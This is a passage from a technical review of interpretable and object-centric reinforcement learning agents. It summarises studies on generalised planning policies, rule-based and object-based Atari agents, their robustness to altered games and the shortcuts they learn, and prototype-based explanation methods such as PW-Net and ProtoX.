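| Domain | Training | Test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building several towers from blocks | 4–7 blocks | Up to 20 blocks | 100% |
| Carrying balls with two grippers | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 100% |
| Operating a lift | 2–8 floors | Up to 59 floors | 100% |
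| Visiting cells of a grid | Up to 9 cells | Up to 10 × 10 | 100% |
| Collecting rewards among obstacles | 3–10 cells wide | 15–25 cells wide | 80% |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | Up to 4 nuts | Up to 12 nuts | 68% |
| Delivering packages by truck and plane | Small instances | Larger instances | 36% |

The policy solved all 147 test problems in six of the ten domains. For the single-tower block problems where an ordinary planner could find the shortest solution, the policy's plans had the same total length, 476 steps.

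The failures have several causes. In Logistics, the package domain, the network cannot determine whether a vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city. This kind of network can distinguish two situations only if they differ in a logic with two variables, and this check needs three variables. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added a statement to the state that records whether each package is in the right city, the success rate rose to 91%. A person had to identify the missing information, much as someone would have to add `next_parcel_in_order` to the delivery robot's vocabulary.

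The plans were still 4.5 times as long as the shortest ones, which Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute to the demand for optimal plans. A simple policy that delivers one package at a time works for any number of packages. Finding the shortest combined route for all of them is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and none is likely to exist. Reinforcement learning that penalises every step trains the policy to find the shortest route, and what it learns on small instances may not extend to larger ones. When Ståhlberg and colleagues instead trained the policy to reach the goal without going in circles, it solved 100% of the Logistics problems with plans only 11% longer than optimal.

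This explanation fits Logistics well, but hardness alone doesn't predict failure. Finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is also NP-hard, yet the network succeeded there without a change of objective. Ståhlberg and colleagues expected the same two repairs to work in Grid, a domain of keys and locked doors where the policy solved 79% of the problems, but had not yet shown that they do.

Collecting rewards failed for a simpler reason. Information travels one step per round, so with 30 rounds the network cannot measure distances over 30 steps, and the nearest reward on a large grid may be further away. In the spanner domain, the network could in principle represent a working policy, but training did not find one because it sampled too few dead ends, states in which the agent has too few spanners and no way to get more. When Ståhlberg and colleagues calculated the values of the training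 states exactly, the policy solved every test problem. Under Rajabpour and colleagues' two conditions, the first Logistics policy lacked expressivity and the spanner policy lacked discoverability.

A person can read the network's input, since `on(A, B)` has a plain meaning, but cannot read the policy. After 30 rounds, each block is represented by 64 unlabelled numbers. Ståhlberg and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning offers no meaningful formal language for general policies. Older combinatorial methods produce policies in such a language, some provably correct, but their search requires too much computation as the training problems grow.

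### Two ways to make the policy readable too

NUDGE, which Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues introduced in 2023, expresses the policy as weighted logic rules. For the delivery robot, two of them might be:

```
0.9   step_away(C)      if  cart(C) and close(C)
0.6   step_towards(P)   if  parcel(P) and nearest(P)
```

`C` and `P` are variables, so the first rule applies to any cart, including one the designer adds later. A relation can be true to a degree. If it is true to degree 0.8 that a cart is close, the first rule has a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in a simplified version of the calculation. The second rule has a strength of 0.6 if there is a nearest parcel. The first rule is stronger, so the robot steps away. If the cart is further away and the degree is only 0.3, the first rule's strength falls to 0.27 and the robot heads for the parcel.

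People supply the relations. NUDGE then starts with very general rules, adds conditions to them, and keeps the candidates that best agree with a trained neural policy. Like the driver in NDPS, the neural policy narrows the search but does not act in the finished agent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the rules' weights. Two rules may imply different actions in the same state, so a reader has to consider the weights as well as the rules.

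Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) divide each decision into steps. The first turns the last few images into a list of objects. The second computes relations that people have chosen, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A neural policy learns to act on these relations, and a decision tree that imitates it makes the final choice. For the robot, the tree might test whether the cart is within one cell and then whether it is moving north. A reader can inspect each step's result to find out whether a bad move came from a missed object, an unhelpful relation or a bad test.

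This form is less flexible than NUDGE's when the number of objects changes. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024), the designer fixes in advance how many objects of each class the agent can handle. The system sorts the detected objects by their distance from a key object such as the player, drops any that exceed the limit and fills empty places with zeros. If a robot's state has places for five parcels and there are nine on the floor, the state will leave out four. That might do no harm when the robot only needs the nearest parcel, but leaving out carts could cause a collision.

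### When the objects have to come from pixels

Researchers had tested SCoBots only with true object positions, while the deep networks in the comparisons worked from images. Grandien and colleagues built the first version that learns every stage of the process, starting from pixels, without labelled objects.

A network called SPACE learns to reconstruct each image from a background and a set of separately located objects. Additional training uses motion to help locate objects and encourages similar descriptions of the same object in successive images. A clustering algorithm then sorts the descriptions into classes, and a tracker links objects from one image to the next so the system can compute their speeds. The designers still helped by restricting detection to parts of the screen where relevant objects move, which excludes the score and the timer. The last step chooses the action by a vote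 among if-then rules instead of using a decision tree.

Grandien and colleagues tried four configurations, each pairing a longer or shorter list of relations with a larger or smaller neural policy. The table gives the best average score from each set of four.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy, true objects | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Neural policy, extracted objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
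| Rules, extracted objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Neural policy, raw images | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Boxing, perception was the larger problem: errors in finding the objects lowered the neural policy's score by 32 points, while replacing that policy with rules lowered it by only 6 when the true objects were given. In Pong, perception errors mattered less than the change to rules, although the detector sometimes missed the ball. The rule agent's score of 14.4 in Pong depends on a fortunate configuration. In the other three, it lost to the computer opponent, with average scores between −3.2 and −7.6. Each average comes from only five episodes.

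In Skiing, the extractor was too inaccurate to be worth combining with a policy. It identified about four out of five objects correctly, but it classified many trees as the player. A rule such as "steer left if the player is right of the gate" remains readable despite these errors, but it may be using the position of a tree instead of the player's.

These scores come from unmodified games, so they measure the performance lost to perception errors before any transfer. An extractor that learned what a cart looks like on one floor may also miss the cart after somebody paints it. In *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024) note that researchers had mostly trained and tested object-discovery methods on the same dataset, and report that training on varied real-world images helps such methods find objects in unfamiliar scenes. Their tests measure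 how well a method separates an image into objects, but a policy also needs the right class for each object and the same identity for it from one image to the next.

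## How object-based agents cope with altered Atari games

Even with perfect object detection, a policy can act on the wrong object. The standard example is Pong, where an agent can learn to return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle, because that paddle follows the ball up and down. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues report in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) that both deep and symbolic agents learn this shortcut. The agents' scores drop when the opponent is invisible, or when it stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent.

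### Why a list of objects keeps the shortcut

Suppose the object list gives the height of the ball and of both paddles, measured from the bottom of the screen. These two rules are equally easy to write:

```
A:  if ball.y > player.y:       move up,  else move down
B:  if opponent.y > player.y:   move up,  else move down
```

| Situation | player.y | ball.y | opponent.y | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
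| Ordinary rally, high ball | 60 | 90 | 88 | Up | Up |
| Ordinary rally, low ball | 60 | 35 | 37 | Down | Down |
| Opponent has stopped moving | 60 | 90 | 40 | Up | Down |

Nearly all training states resemble the first two rows, so both rules earn almost the same reward. Naming the objects puts the two heights in separate entries, but their values still rise and fall together. The heights differ in their causal role, since the ball bounces off the agent's paddle wherever the opponent is, but the list doesn't include this information.

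A saliency map can hide flaws in what an agent has learned. Dillies and colleagues show a map for a pixel-based agent with a perfect score in Pong, which suggests that the agent understands it should send the ball past the opponent. When the opponent is hidden, the same agent moves down and misses the ball.

In a readable policy, the shortcut appears as a test on `opponent.y`, and anyone who knows Pong can question it. It is also simple to fix in an agent such as SCoBots, which acts on human-chosen relations between objects. The designer deletes the relations that involve the opponent's paddle and retrains the policy, which can then no longer express rule B. This fix depends on somebody noticing that the test is wrong, and it works only where the agent can play without the deleted object. In Boxing, for example, the agent needs to perceive its opponent to aim its punches.

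### Easier games, lower scores

Other Atari games show the same pattern as Pong. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 15 games altered with HackAtari, which overwrites values in the emulated console's memory. They focused on variations that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The agents, all trained only on the original games, included six that learn from pixels (DQN, MDQN, C51, i-DQN, IMPALA and PPO) and several object-based ones. More than 120 people took part in their human study.

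Most people's scores improved on the altered games. IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15. SCoBots lost about 20% overall, and less than 30% on nine games.

People have one advantage over the agents because they can notice a change and adjust while they play, whereas the agents' policies stayed fixed. But a simplified game should require little adjustment, since a player who can return the ball against a moving opponent can also do so when the opponent is stationary.

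The advantage of SCoBots is harder to interpret because they received objects and hand-picked relations, while IMPALA received images. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of a readable policy. The early comparisons in Karel have the same weakness, since programs and networks had different inputs. The percentages also do not show which agent plays the altered games better.

### New colours and new behaviour

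Overall percentages also mix two kinds of change. Recolouring the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, doesn't alter an object list that has no colour attribute, so a policy that reads only the list must act as before. This robustness comes from the choice of attributes, and it assumes that the extractor still finds the cars.

If the cars start to move differently, the list does change, and a policy that learned to time its steps to the old traffic can fail. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested both kinds of change on agents with different inputs. Their method, OCCAM, draws a box around each object and blanks out the rest of the image. The result is still an image, so an ordinary convolutional network can learn from it without a list of attributes.

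OCCAM comes in four versions. Object masks keep the original pixels inside each object's box, while binary masks fill every box with the same value. Class masks use one value for each type of object, and planes put each type in a separate image. Blüml and colleagues trained agents on each version, on ordinary greyscale images, and on a list of objects, using the same learning algorithm and 40 million frames per game. They then tested the agents on altered games without further training.

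On the original games, the masked agents matched or beat both alternatives. They also coped well with new colours, especially when the masks had removed colour altogether. Changes to the behaviour of objects still hurt them, and in Freeway altered traffic caused a large drop. In Pong, the results depended heavily on the input:

| Input | Original Pong | Opponent stops | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
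| Greyscale image | 21.00 | −4.38 | Not reported |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| Object list | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

All six agents scored perfectly in training, but the one with the object list lost every point when the opponent stopped, doing worse than the agent with no object information. Deep agents trained directly on these variations score as well as they do on the original game, so the altered games are not too difficult to learn. The last column also shows that an agent can win without seeing the opponent, which suggests that deleting the opponent from an object list would do little harm in Pong.

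It is less clear why the masks helped. Blüml and colleagues point out that a convolutional network looks for patterns in small areas of an image, and the ball is the object that comes close to the agent's paddle. In a list, the heights of the ball and the opponent are just two numbers among others. That may explain why the agent given a list failed, but not why the greyscale agent did, since it used the same type of network as the agent given masks. Pong's background is also nearly plain, so masking removes little from the picture. The averages come from only three training runs per input, and the reported interval for binary masks is −2 to 20, so some runs may have learned the shortcut and others not.

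Masking can hurt performance when the background matters. In Riverraid, the player flies along a river and must not hit the banks, which the masks remove. The masked agents scored as well as the greyscale one in the original game because they could learn the river's fixed course by playing. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the greyscale agent's score fell by 15%, from 7,849 to 6,689, while the masked agents' scores fell by 63% to 67%.

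OCCAM's policy is also not readable, because it is still a convolutional network that a person cannot inspect for other shortcuts. OCCAM did reduce the Pong shortcut without anyone having to find it first, and Blüml and colleagues conclude that reducing such shortcuts does not require symbolic extraction. But the experiments still used a specialised extractor, since the boxes came from OCAtari, a tool made for these games.

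*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), a later study by largely the same group, focuses on planes, which it calls object channels. These channels substantially improved zero-shot robustness to controlled changes in Atari games. Agents given both the channels and the ordinary image were also more robust than agents given the image alone, and they needed less training. The combination seems a sensible response to the Riverraid problem, because the image still shows the river banks.

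### Learning the rules of the game

Dillies and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to work out what causes what before choosing actions. Their method, COMET, extracts a causal world model, a set of readable equations for how each object moves. It needs access to the console's memory, where the game stores its variables. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the screen, the memory and the player's actions during play, and detect the objects in each image.
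2. Find the memory cells that determine each object's visible properties. The search uses symbolic regression, which tries out formulas and favours simple ones that fit the data.
3. Find a formula for how each of those cells changes from one step to the next. If the formula contains a new cell, analyse that one too.
4. When no new cells appear, ask a language model to name the variables.

For the height of the ball in Pong, the result has this form:

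$$\text{ball}.y = m_i - 14, \qquad m_i \leftarrow m_i + m_j$$

The first formula shows that memory cell $m_i$ stores the ball's height with an offset of 14. The second adds the value of $m_j$ at every step, so $m_j$ must be the ball's vertical speed, and the language model labelled it correctly.

Dillies and colleagues applied COMET to Pong and Freeway, using one human-played game of each, about 8,000 steps long. They checked some results against published lists of what the memory cells mean, and others by changing a cell and watching the screen. For instance, setting the ball's horizontal speed to zero made it move straight up and down. In Freeway, COMET also detected that some cars move only on every third or fourth frame, timed by a counter in memory.

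In Pong, however, COMET learned the correlation it was meant to remove. Its model uses the ball's vertical speed as the speed of the opponent's paddle. The opponent actually moves down when the ball is below it, but that rule requires a more complicated formula, and copying the ball's speed fits nearly all of the recorded steps. COMET made a similar but harmless mistake in Freeway, where it used a memory cell that always equals −1 during play instead of a constant.

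More recordings of ordinary play would probably not correct the Pong error, because the two speeds would still match, but intervening in the game could. If COMET changed the ball's speed and the opponent's movement did not immediately change too, the simple formula would have to be wrong. Dillies and colleagues made such changes by hand and planned to build them into the method. COMET can recover much of a game's mechanics, but the team had not yet trained an agent with the model, so there are no results on transfer. An agent that planned with this model might still return the ball when the opponent stops, because the equations for the ball are right and only the opponent's movement is modelled wrongly.

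### Rebuilding the games

Once researchers know a game's rules they can rebuild it, as Dillies and colleagues had already begun to do with Pong. JAXtari, released in 2026 by Delfosse and colleagues, rebuilds 45 Atari games in code that anyone can edit. HackAtari can change only what the original game keeps in memory, so most of its variations switch something off, such as the monkeys that attack the player in Kangaroo. The positions of the ladders in that game are not kept in memory, so HackAtari cannot move them. JAXtari can, which should expose programs that ignore ladder positions because they never changed in training. It can also penalise the player for punching, or turn a bonus into a hazard.

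The rebuilt games are close but not exact copies. Language models compared the code with the original manuals, people played the old and new versions side by side, and agents learned at similar rates in both. But small differences in timing and random numbers prevent a policy trained on the original from working directly in the copy, a sign of how narrowly deep policies fit the game they trained on.

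Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on 15 unmodified games and then ran them on altered versions. Performance fell on most of these. In several games, pixel-based agents failed when the game was simplified or when only the graphics changed. The earlier HackAtari results therefore do not depend on one emulator or one way of editing the games.

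Training in JAXtari is faster with object input than with pixels because the computer doesn't have to draw the screen. On a single graphics processor, 100 million steps took an average of 8 minutes with objects and 32 minutes with pixels. This makes it practical to train on many variations at once, but faster training doesn't prevent agents from learning shortcuts. The standard object input is also a flat list of positions and other attributes, the same general form as the list that failed completely in Pong.

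### Positions relative to the player

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of object and pixel input on altered games. They suspected that object lists transfer badly because the lists give objects' positions on the screen. In Asterix, the player moves between horizontal platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. A cauldron five pixels to the player's right requires the same move on every platform, but its coordinates differ, so the agent has to relearn the move for each platform.

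Their alternative, ORCA, measures everything from one chosen object, the anchor, which in the Atari games is the player. If object $i$ has position $p_i$ and velocity $v_i$, and the anchor has $p_a$ and $v_a$, the agent receives

$$p_i - p_a \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_i - v_a$$

The cauldron is then always at (5, 0). Derstroff and colleagues used each type of coordinates to train both a simple network, which takes the objects in a fixed order, and a transformer, which can take any number of objects in any order. The first column of results shows the human-normalised score on 13 original games. The other columns show how much performance each agent lost when the whole picture shifted and when the agent played HackAtari variations, with ten games in each test.

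| Input and network | Original score | Loss, shifted picture | Loss, HackAtari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, convolutional network | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Screen positions, simple network | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Relative positions, simple network | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Relative positions, transformer | 1.10 | 1% | 4% |

Shifting the picture is an easy test for agents that use relative positions, because these positions, like the taxi's wall relations, stay the same when everything moves by the same amount. The small losses in the two relative-position rows are therefore only chance variation between games. The HackAtari column is more informative, as both object-based agents lost far more than the pixel-based agent when they used screen positions, but about as little as it did when they used relative positions.

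This may help explain why SCoBots kept so much of their performance, since the relations they use include distances between objects. The explanation is a guess, because nobody has yet tested SCoBots with and without those relations on the altered games.

The pixel-based agent lost only 7%, whereas Blüml, Tatai and colleagues found a collapse. Percentages from the two studies should not be compared, because the studies used different sets of games and measured losses differently. Derstroff and colleagues count points from the lowest possible score, while the performance-change formula counts them from the score of random play, which usually makes the same drop look larger.

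Relative positions do not remove the Pong shortcut either, because subtracting the player's vertical position from both the ball's and the opponent's leaves two numbers that are still almost equal. But with relative positions, the agent does not have to learn the same response separately in each part of the screen.

The method also needs a person to choose the anchor. Derstroff and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in Tag, a simple game in which the agent must catch a target among moving distractors. The transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. With a fixed landmark it made only 1.4, close to the 1.8 it made with absolute positions, even though measuring from a landmark also cancels any shift of the whole scene. With a distractor as the anchor, it made 0.7.

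## Decisions explained by prototype states

An object-based policy needs a named attribute or relation for everything it reacts to, but some situations are easier to show than to define. Most drivers recognise a sharp left-hand bend at once but would struggle to describe it as a list of positions. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) let the designer supply example states instead. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) replaces the last step of a trained neural agent with a comparison between the current state and these examples, which makes only that step interpretable by design.

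### From example states to a steering command

A typical neural agent has two parts. An encoder turns the input, such as an image of the road, into a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, and a final layer computes the actions as weighted sums of those numbers. PW-Net keeps the encoder, discards the final layer and works as follows:

1. Before training, the designer picks a prototype state for each concept the agent should use. For driving, the concepts are a left turn, a right turn, accelerating and braking, according to the code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*.
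2. The encoder turns the current state and each prototype into numbers.
3. For each prototype, a small projection network transforms both lists of numbers, so that the comparison can concentrate on what matters for that concept.
4. A formula scores how close the two transformed lists are.
5. A weight matrix, which the designer sets by hand, turns the scores into actions.

If $d_j$ is the distance between the current state and prototype $j$ after the projection, the score and the actions are

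$$\text{sim}_j = \ln\frac{d_j^2 + 1}{d_j^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\text{sim}_j$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the state and the prototype coincide. As they move apart, the score falls towards zero.

Suppose a racing car has three prototypes and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Negative steering values mean left.

| Prototype | $d^2$ | Similarity | Weight for steering | Weight for acceleration |
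|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.25 | 1.57 | −1 | 0 |
| Right turn | 4.00 | 0.22 | +1 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0 | +1 |

The steering sum is −1.57 + 0.22 = −1.35. The hyperbolic tangent, which keeps steering between −1 and 1, turns this into −0.87, a hard left. The acceleration is 0.68. The agent steers left because the current state is much closer to the left-turn example than to the right-turn one, and the designer can show both pictures to explain the decision.

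The designer cannot show why the first distance is 0.25. Dobravec and Žabkar (2026), in *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the original agent drives while training adjusts the projections until PW-Net's actions match the agent's recorded actions. The encoder, prototypes and weights stay fixed. If the original agent has learned to steer left at a particular tree, training will therefore tend to place states with that tree near the left-turn prototype. PW-Net then keeps the shortcut, but the explanation shows a picture of a bend, which makes the decision look like good driving. In a program, the same shortcut would at least appear as a test for a tree.

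### What PW-Net costs and whether it helps people

Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net performs no worse than the neural agents it wraps. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, a 2023 follow-up by Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, gives average scores of 218.6 for PW-Net and 218.4 for the original agent in Car Racing, which rewards fast driving that stays on the road. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, PW-Net scored slightly lower than the original agent (10.7 against 11.9) and chose the same action in 89% of states.

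The user study compared PW-Nets with standard interpretability methods and unexplained black boxes. Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Nets improved task performance and trust calibration, which means relying on the agent when it is likely to succeed and not when it is likely to fail. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) take the result to show that human-picked prototypes help people predict both the successes and the failures of an agent.

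A related module, CW-Net, explains a self-driving car's decisions with named concepts instead of example states. MIT AeroAstro reports that in online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas, these explanations significantly improved people's predictions of how the car would behave. This is evidence that explanations can help people predict what a car will do, but not that example states are the best kind of explanation.

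### States that look alike but need different actions

Any method that compares states needs a notion of similarity, but states that look alike can require different actions. Suppose the delivery robot uses a camera, and the cart is just south of the cell between the robot and the last parcel. If the cart faces north, it may roll into that cell, so the robot should take the detour. If it faces south, the collision risk disappears, the Q-value of going east rises from 2.1 to 7.1, and the robot should go straight ahead. The two images differ only in the few pixels that show which end of the cart is the front.

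*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes visual similarity from what it calls scenario similarity. Two states belong to the same scenario if the agent takes the same action for similar reasons. In Super Mario Bros., a pipe and a hole look nothing alike, but Mario has to jump in both cases. ProtoX imitates an agent to explain it but doesn't replace it, so its explanations are post hoc. It needs recordings of the agent's states and actions but no access to the agent's network or the game.

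ProtoX first trains an encoder on groups of four states. The second state is close in time to the first and has the same action, the third is close in time but has a different action, and the fourth comes from another part of the game. The training pulls the first two together and pushes the others away. An extra layer then adapts the encoder's output to the task, with a penalty for changing distances too much. Before this layer, the states nearest to a jump over a hole are other jumps over the hole. After it, they also include a jump over a pipe.

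ProtoX learns its prototypes during training and regularly replaces each one with the nearest recorded state so that people can look at it. Each prototype adds evidence for or against every action, and ProtoX predicts the action with the most evidence. Ragodos and colleagues started with 350 prototypes for the first Mario level and needed only 17 after merging the duplicates.

They paid special attention to flip points, when the agent changes its action. For example, Mario runs towards a pipe in one frame and has to jump in the next, though the two frames are almost identical. The table shows how often ProtoX and an ordinary imitation network each chose the same action as the original agent.

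| Game | Prototypes | ProtoX, all states | Network, all states | ProtoX, flip points | Network, flip points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

Prototypes lower fidelity by an average of three percentage points over all states. At the flip points, they lower it by 12 points in Seaquest and 10 in the later Mario level, so ProtoX is least reliable in some of the moments people most want explained.

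Ragodos and colleagues also used ProtoX to diagnose a Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal state to one from the start of the game, where the way is clear. To find out what the match depended on, the researchers covered parts of the image, and only the sky seemed to matter. They concluded that the agent attends to the sky. But the similarity score is computed by ProtoX, which is a separate network from the agent. If an agent runs right in nearly every state, ProtoX can imitate it without using the enemy, whether or not the agent's own network uses it.

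Even a faithful prototype can be hard to understand. The expert agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, shoots at enemies before they enter the screen, so some of its prototypes show a submarine firing with no target in view. Someone who doesn't know the game could not guess why.

### Letting an algorithm pick the examples

Hand-picking prototypes takes time and needs somebody who can recognise a good example, so later work tries to automate it, but the obvious methods fail. When Vamshi and Yang clustered the states for each action and used the cluster centres as prototypes, the return in Car Racing dropped from about 220 to −2. When Borzillo and colleagues trained PW-Net's prototypes and weights directly, the return was 112.

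Shared-PW-Net also starts from cluster centres, but it puts the prototypes in a common pool. Each action has two or three slots, and training determines which prototype fills each slot, so several actions can share one prototype. Like ProtoX, it regularly replaces the learned prototypes with real states. Shared-PW-Net scored 219.4 in Car Racing and 13.0 in Pong, at least as good as PW-Net in both, but its driving actions were further from the original agent's, with a mean squared error of 0.44 against PW-Net's 0.06.

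The prototype pictures in Shared-PW-Net have less clear meanings than those in PW-Net. In PW-Net, the left-turn prototype represents a left turn because the designer chose it for that purpose and fixed its effect. In one Shared-PW-Net model, a picture of a left-hand bend serves both steering and acceleration, and two pictures of right-hand bends serve both steering and braking. Borzillo and colleagues interpret the acceleration examples as roads that are straight or gently curved. This interpretation is plausible, but a person has to work it out afterwards, and they did not test whether other people would reach the same one.

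Principal Prototype Analysis, Vamshi and Yang's method, keeps PW-Net unchanged and automates only the choice of prototypes. It records the original agent's behaviour and labels each state with one action. A small network then rearranges the encoded states so that those with the same label lie close together and neighbouring states stay neighbours. For each action, training also moves a reference point into the middle of the states with that label, and the real state nearest to that point becomes the prototype.

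| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Principal Prototype Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |

The automatic prototypes clearly preserve performance. The table is weaker evidence that they can replace human judgement, because people picked PW-Net's prototypes only for Car Racing and Pong. For the other four tasks, Vamshi and Yang chose them by a fixed rule.

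The labels also simplify what the agent does. When the car brakes and turns at once, the state gets only the label of the stronger action. For simulated bodies, the method uses the size of each action regardless of direction, so bending a joint and straightening it with equal force count as the same class. Car Racing avoids this because left and right have separate labels.

Vamshi and Yang say that nobody could pick prototypes by hand for Humanoid Standup, a task in which a simulated body with 17 controls has to get up. Each state is a long list of physical measurements, with no picture. But if people can't recognise a good prototype in such a list, they probably can't learn much from one that an algorithm has chosen.

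For Car Racing, Vamshi and Yang tested the prototypes on people. One group of 25 saw pictures of the prototypes, and another group of 25 learned only that the car had trained on millions of simulations. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in the same 20 scenes. Ten scenes came from the standard game, in which the car drove safely. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, in which it failed. The groups gave similar ratings for the familiar scenes. For the unfamiliar scenes, the group without prototypes overestimated the car's safety, and the group with prototypes gave more accurate ratings.

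Participants in this study had to predict what would happen to the driving agent after the task changed, which the action-prediction tests of other readable policies do not require. However, every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure. The prototype pictures show ordinary roads, so participants could do well by noticing when a scene looked unlike the pictures, without understanding how the agent drives. A better test would include unfamiliar roads that the agent handles well and ordinary ones where it crashes.

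Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They slightly preferred the human-picked examples for every action except acceleration, where the ratings were about equal.

### Why a new task needs new prototypes

PW-Net's prototypes depend on one encoder and one set of actions. Another agent's encoder produces different numbers for the same picture of a bend, so the designer could keep the picture but would have to encode it again and retrain the projections. If the new task has an action the old one lacked, such as calling a lift, the weight matrix has no row for it.

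A change in dynamics is a problem even if the encoder and the actions stay the same. Ice that doesn't show in the image leaves every similarity score unchanged, so the car gets the same steering command and may skid. The delivery robot has the same problem with wet patches, which are missing from its object list.

Moving to another domain requires a new agent and new prototypes. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, used a prototype-based policy to run a solar power station with a battery and hydrogen storage, which earns money by storing energy and selling it when the price is right. A picture of a left turn is useless in that setting, so the researchers trained a new agent and designed new prototypical situations. They judged the result effective in four configurations of the plant, which shows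 that the method can work outside games.

Dobravec and Žabkar use recorded sequences as prototypes instead of single states, so an explanation can refer to how a situation developed. One policy in their experiments drives in Car Racing, with prototypes of 100 steps. Another controls the voltage in a simulation of a real Slovenian power network, with prototypes that each cover a day, such as one with strong sunshine and high voltages. An algorithm selected the prototypes separately for each domain. Dobravec and Žabkar assume that the dynamics stay the same, and they warn that their method may miss rare but dangerous events because it selects typical sequences.

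No study appears to have trained human-readable prototypes on one task and then measured their return, without retraining, with new dynamics, a new goal or a new domain. Car Racing generates its tracks automatically, so the results above include new layouts of a familiar kind. The modified roads in Vamshi and Yang's user study come closest to a harder test, but that study measured people's predictions in scenes where the agent failed. Vamshi and Yang leave transfer between tasks to future work.

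### Learned prototypes that carry over

Two methods that use the word "prototype" differently have better evidence of transfer. *Online Prototype Alignment for Few-shot Policy Transfer* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a prototype as a category of objects that have the same function. For example, if an agent has learned to collect apples for points and then enters a game where pears earn points, it can treat pears as apples and keep its old policy. Pruthi and colleagues proposed a similar regrouping for keys and locks that swap colours.

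Online Prototype Alignment (OPA) trains a separate exploration policy to find out what unfamiliar objects do. During training, OPA hides the identities of familiar objects and rewards the exploration policy for actions that help a second network infer them. In a new game, OPA detects which objects did not appear in training, then explores for a few episodes and assigns each new object to a known category.

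Yi and colleagues tested this in Hunter, a grid game, by giving every object a new appearance. OPA reached 80% of its original performance after one episode and matched it after four, about 100 steps in total. A standard agent without this step scored about zero. A method that translates the new images into the old ones reached 11%, and needed three million further training steps to reach 91%. In one version of the game, OPA's exploration identified all the objects correctly within a single episode in 86% of cases, compared with 32% for random exploration.

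OPA must be refitted with new experience, although very little is enough, so this is not zero-shot transfer. It assumes that the dynamics and rewards stay the same, so that every new object has a counterpart in the old game. A fruit that first earns points and later poisons the player would have no counterpart. Each grid square in Hunter also contains exactly one object, so OPA does not have to find objects in an image. A person could read the resulting list of matches, such as "pear means apple", but the policy that uses it is still a neural network. Combining OPA with readable example states might make it possible to explain what the agent does near a pear by showing a picture of an apple, but Yi and colleagues did not try this.

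*Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) describes Proto-RL, an agent that reuses its prototypes when the goal changes. The agent first explores an environment without any reward and learns 512 prototypes, each a list of 128 numbers, that spread over the states it has visited. It uses them to estimate which regions it has rarely visited and should explore next. For each later task in the same environment, the agent keeps the encoder and the prototypes and learns a new policy. Yarats and colleagues found that Proto-RL worked significantly better than earlier methods on a set of simulated control tasks, especially when rewards were rare.

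These prototypes are not meant for people to read, and 512 would be too many. They can be used for several goals because they represent the situations an agent can be in without specifying what to do there. A PW-Net designer could try to separate situations from actions in the same way. If the robot now had to load its parcels onto the cart, the example of a cart beside the next cell would still be useful, and the designer could change its weight so that the robot approaches the cart instead of stepping away. It is unclear whether this would work, because the projections that measure similarity were trained to imitate a robot that avoids carts.

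## Rewards split into named components

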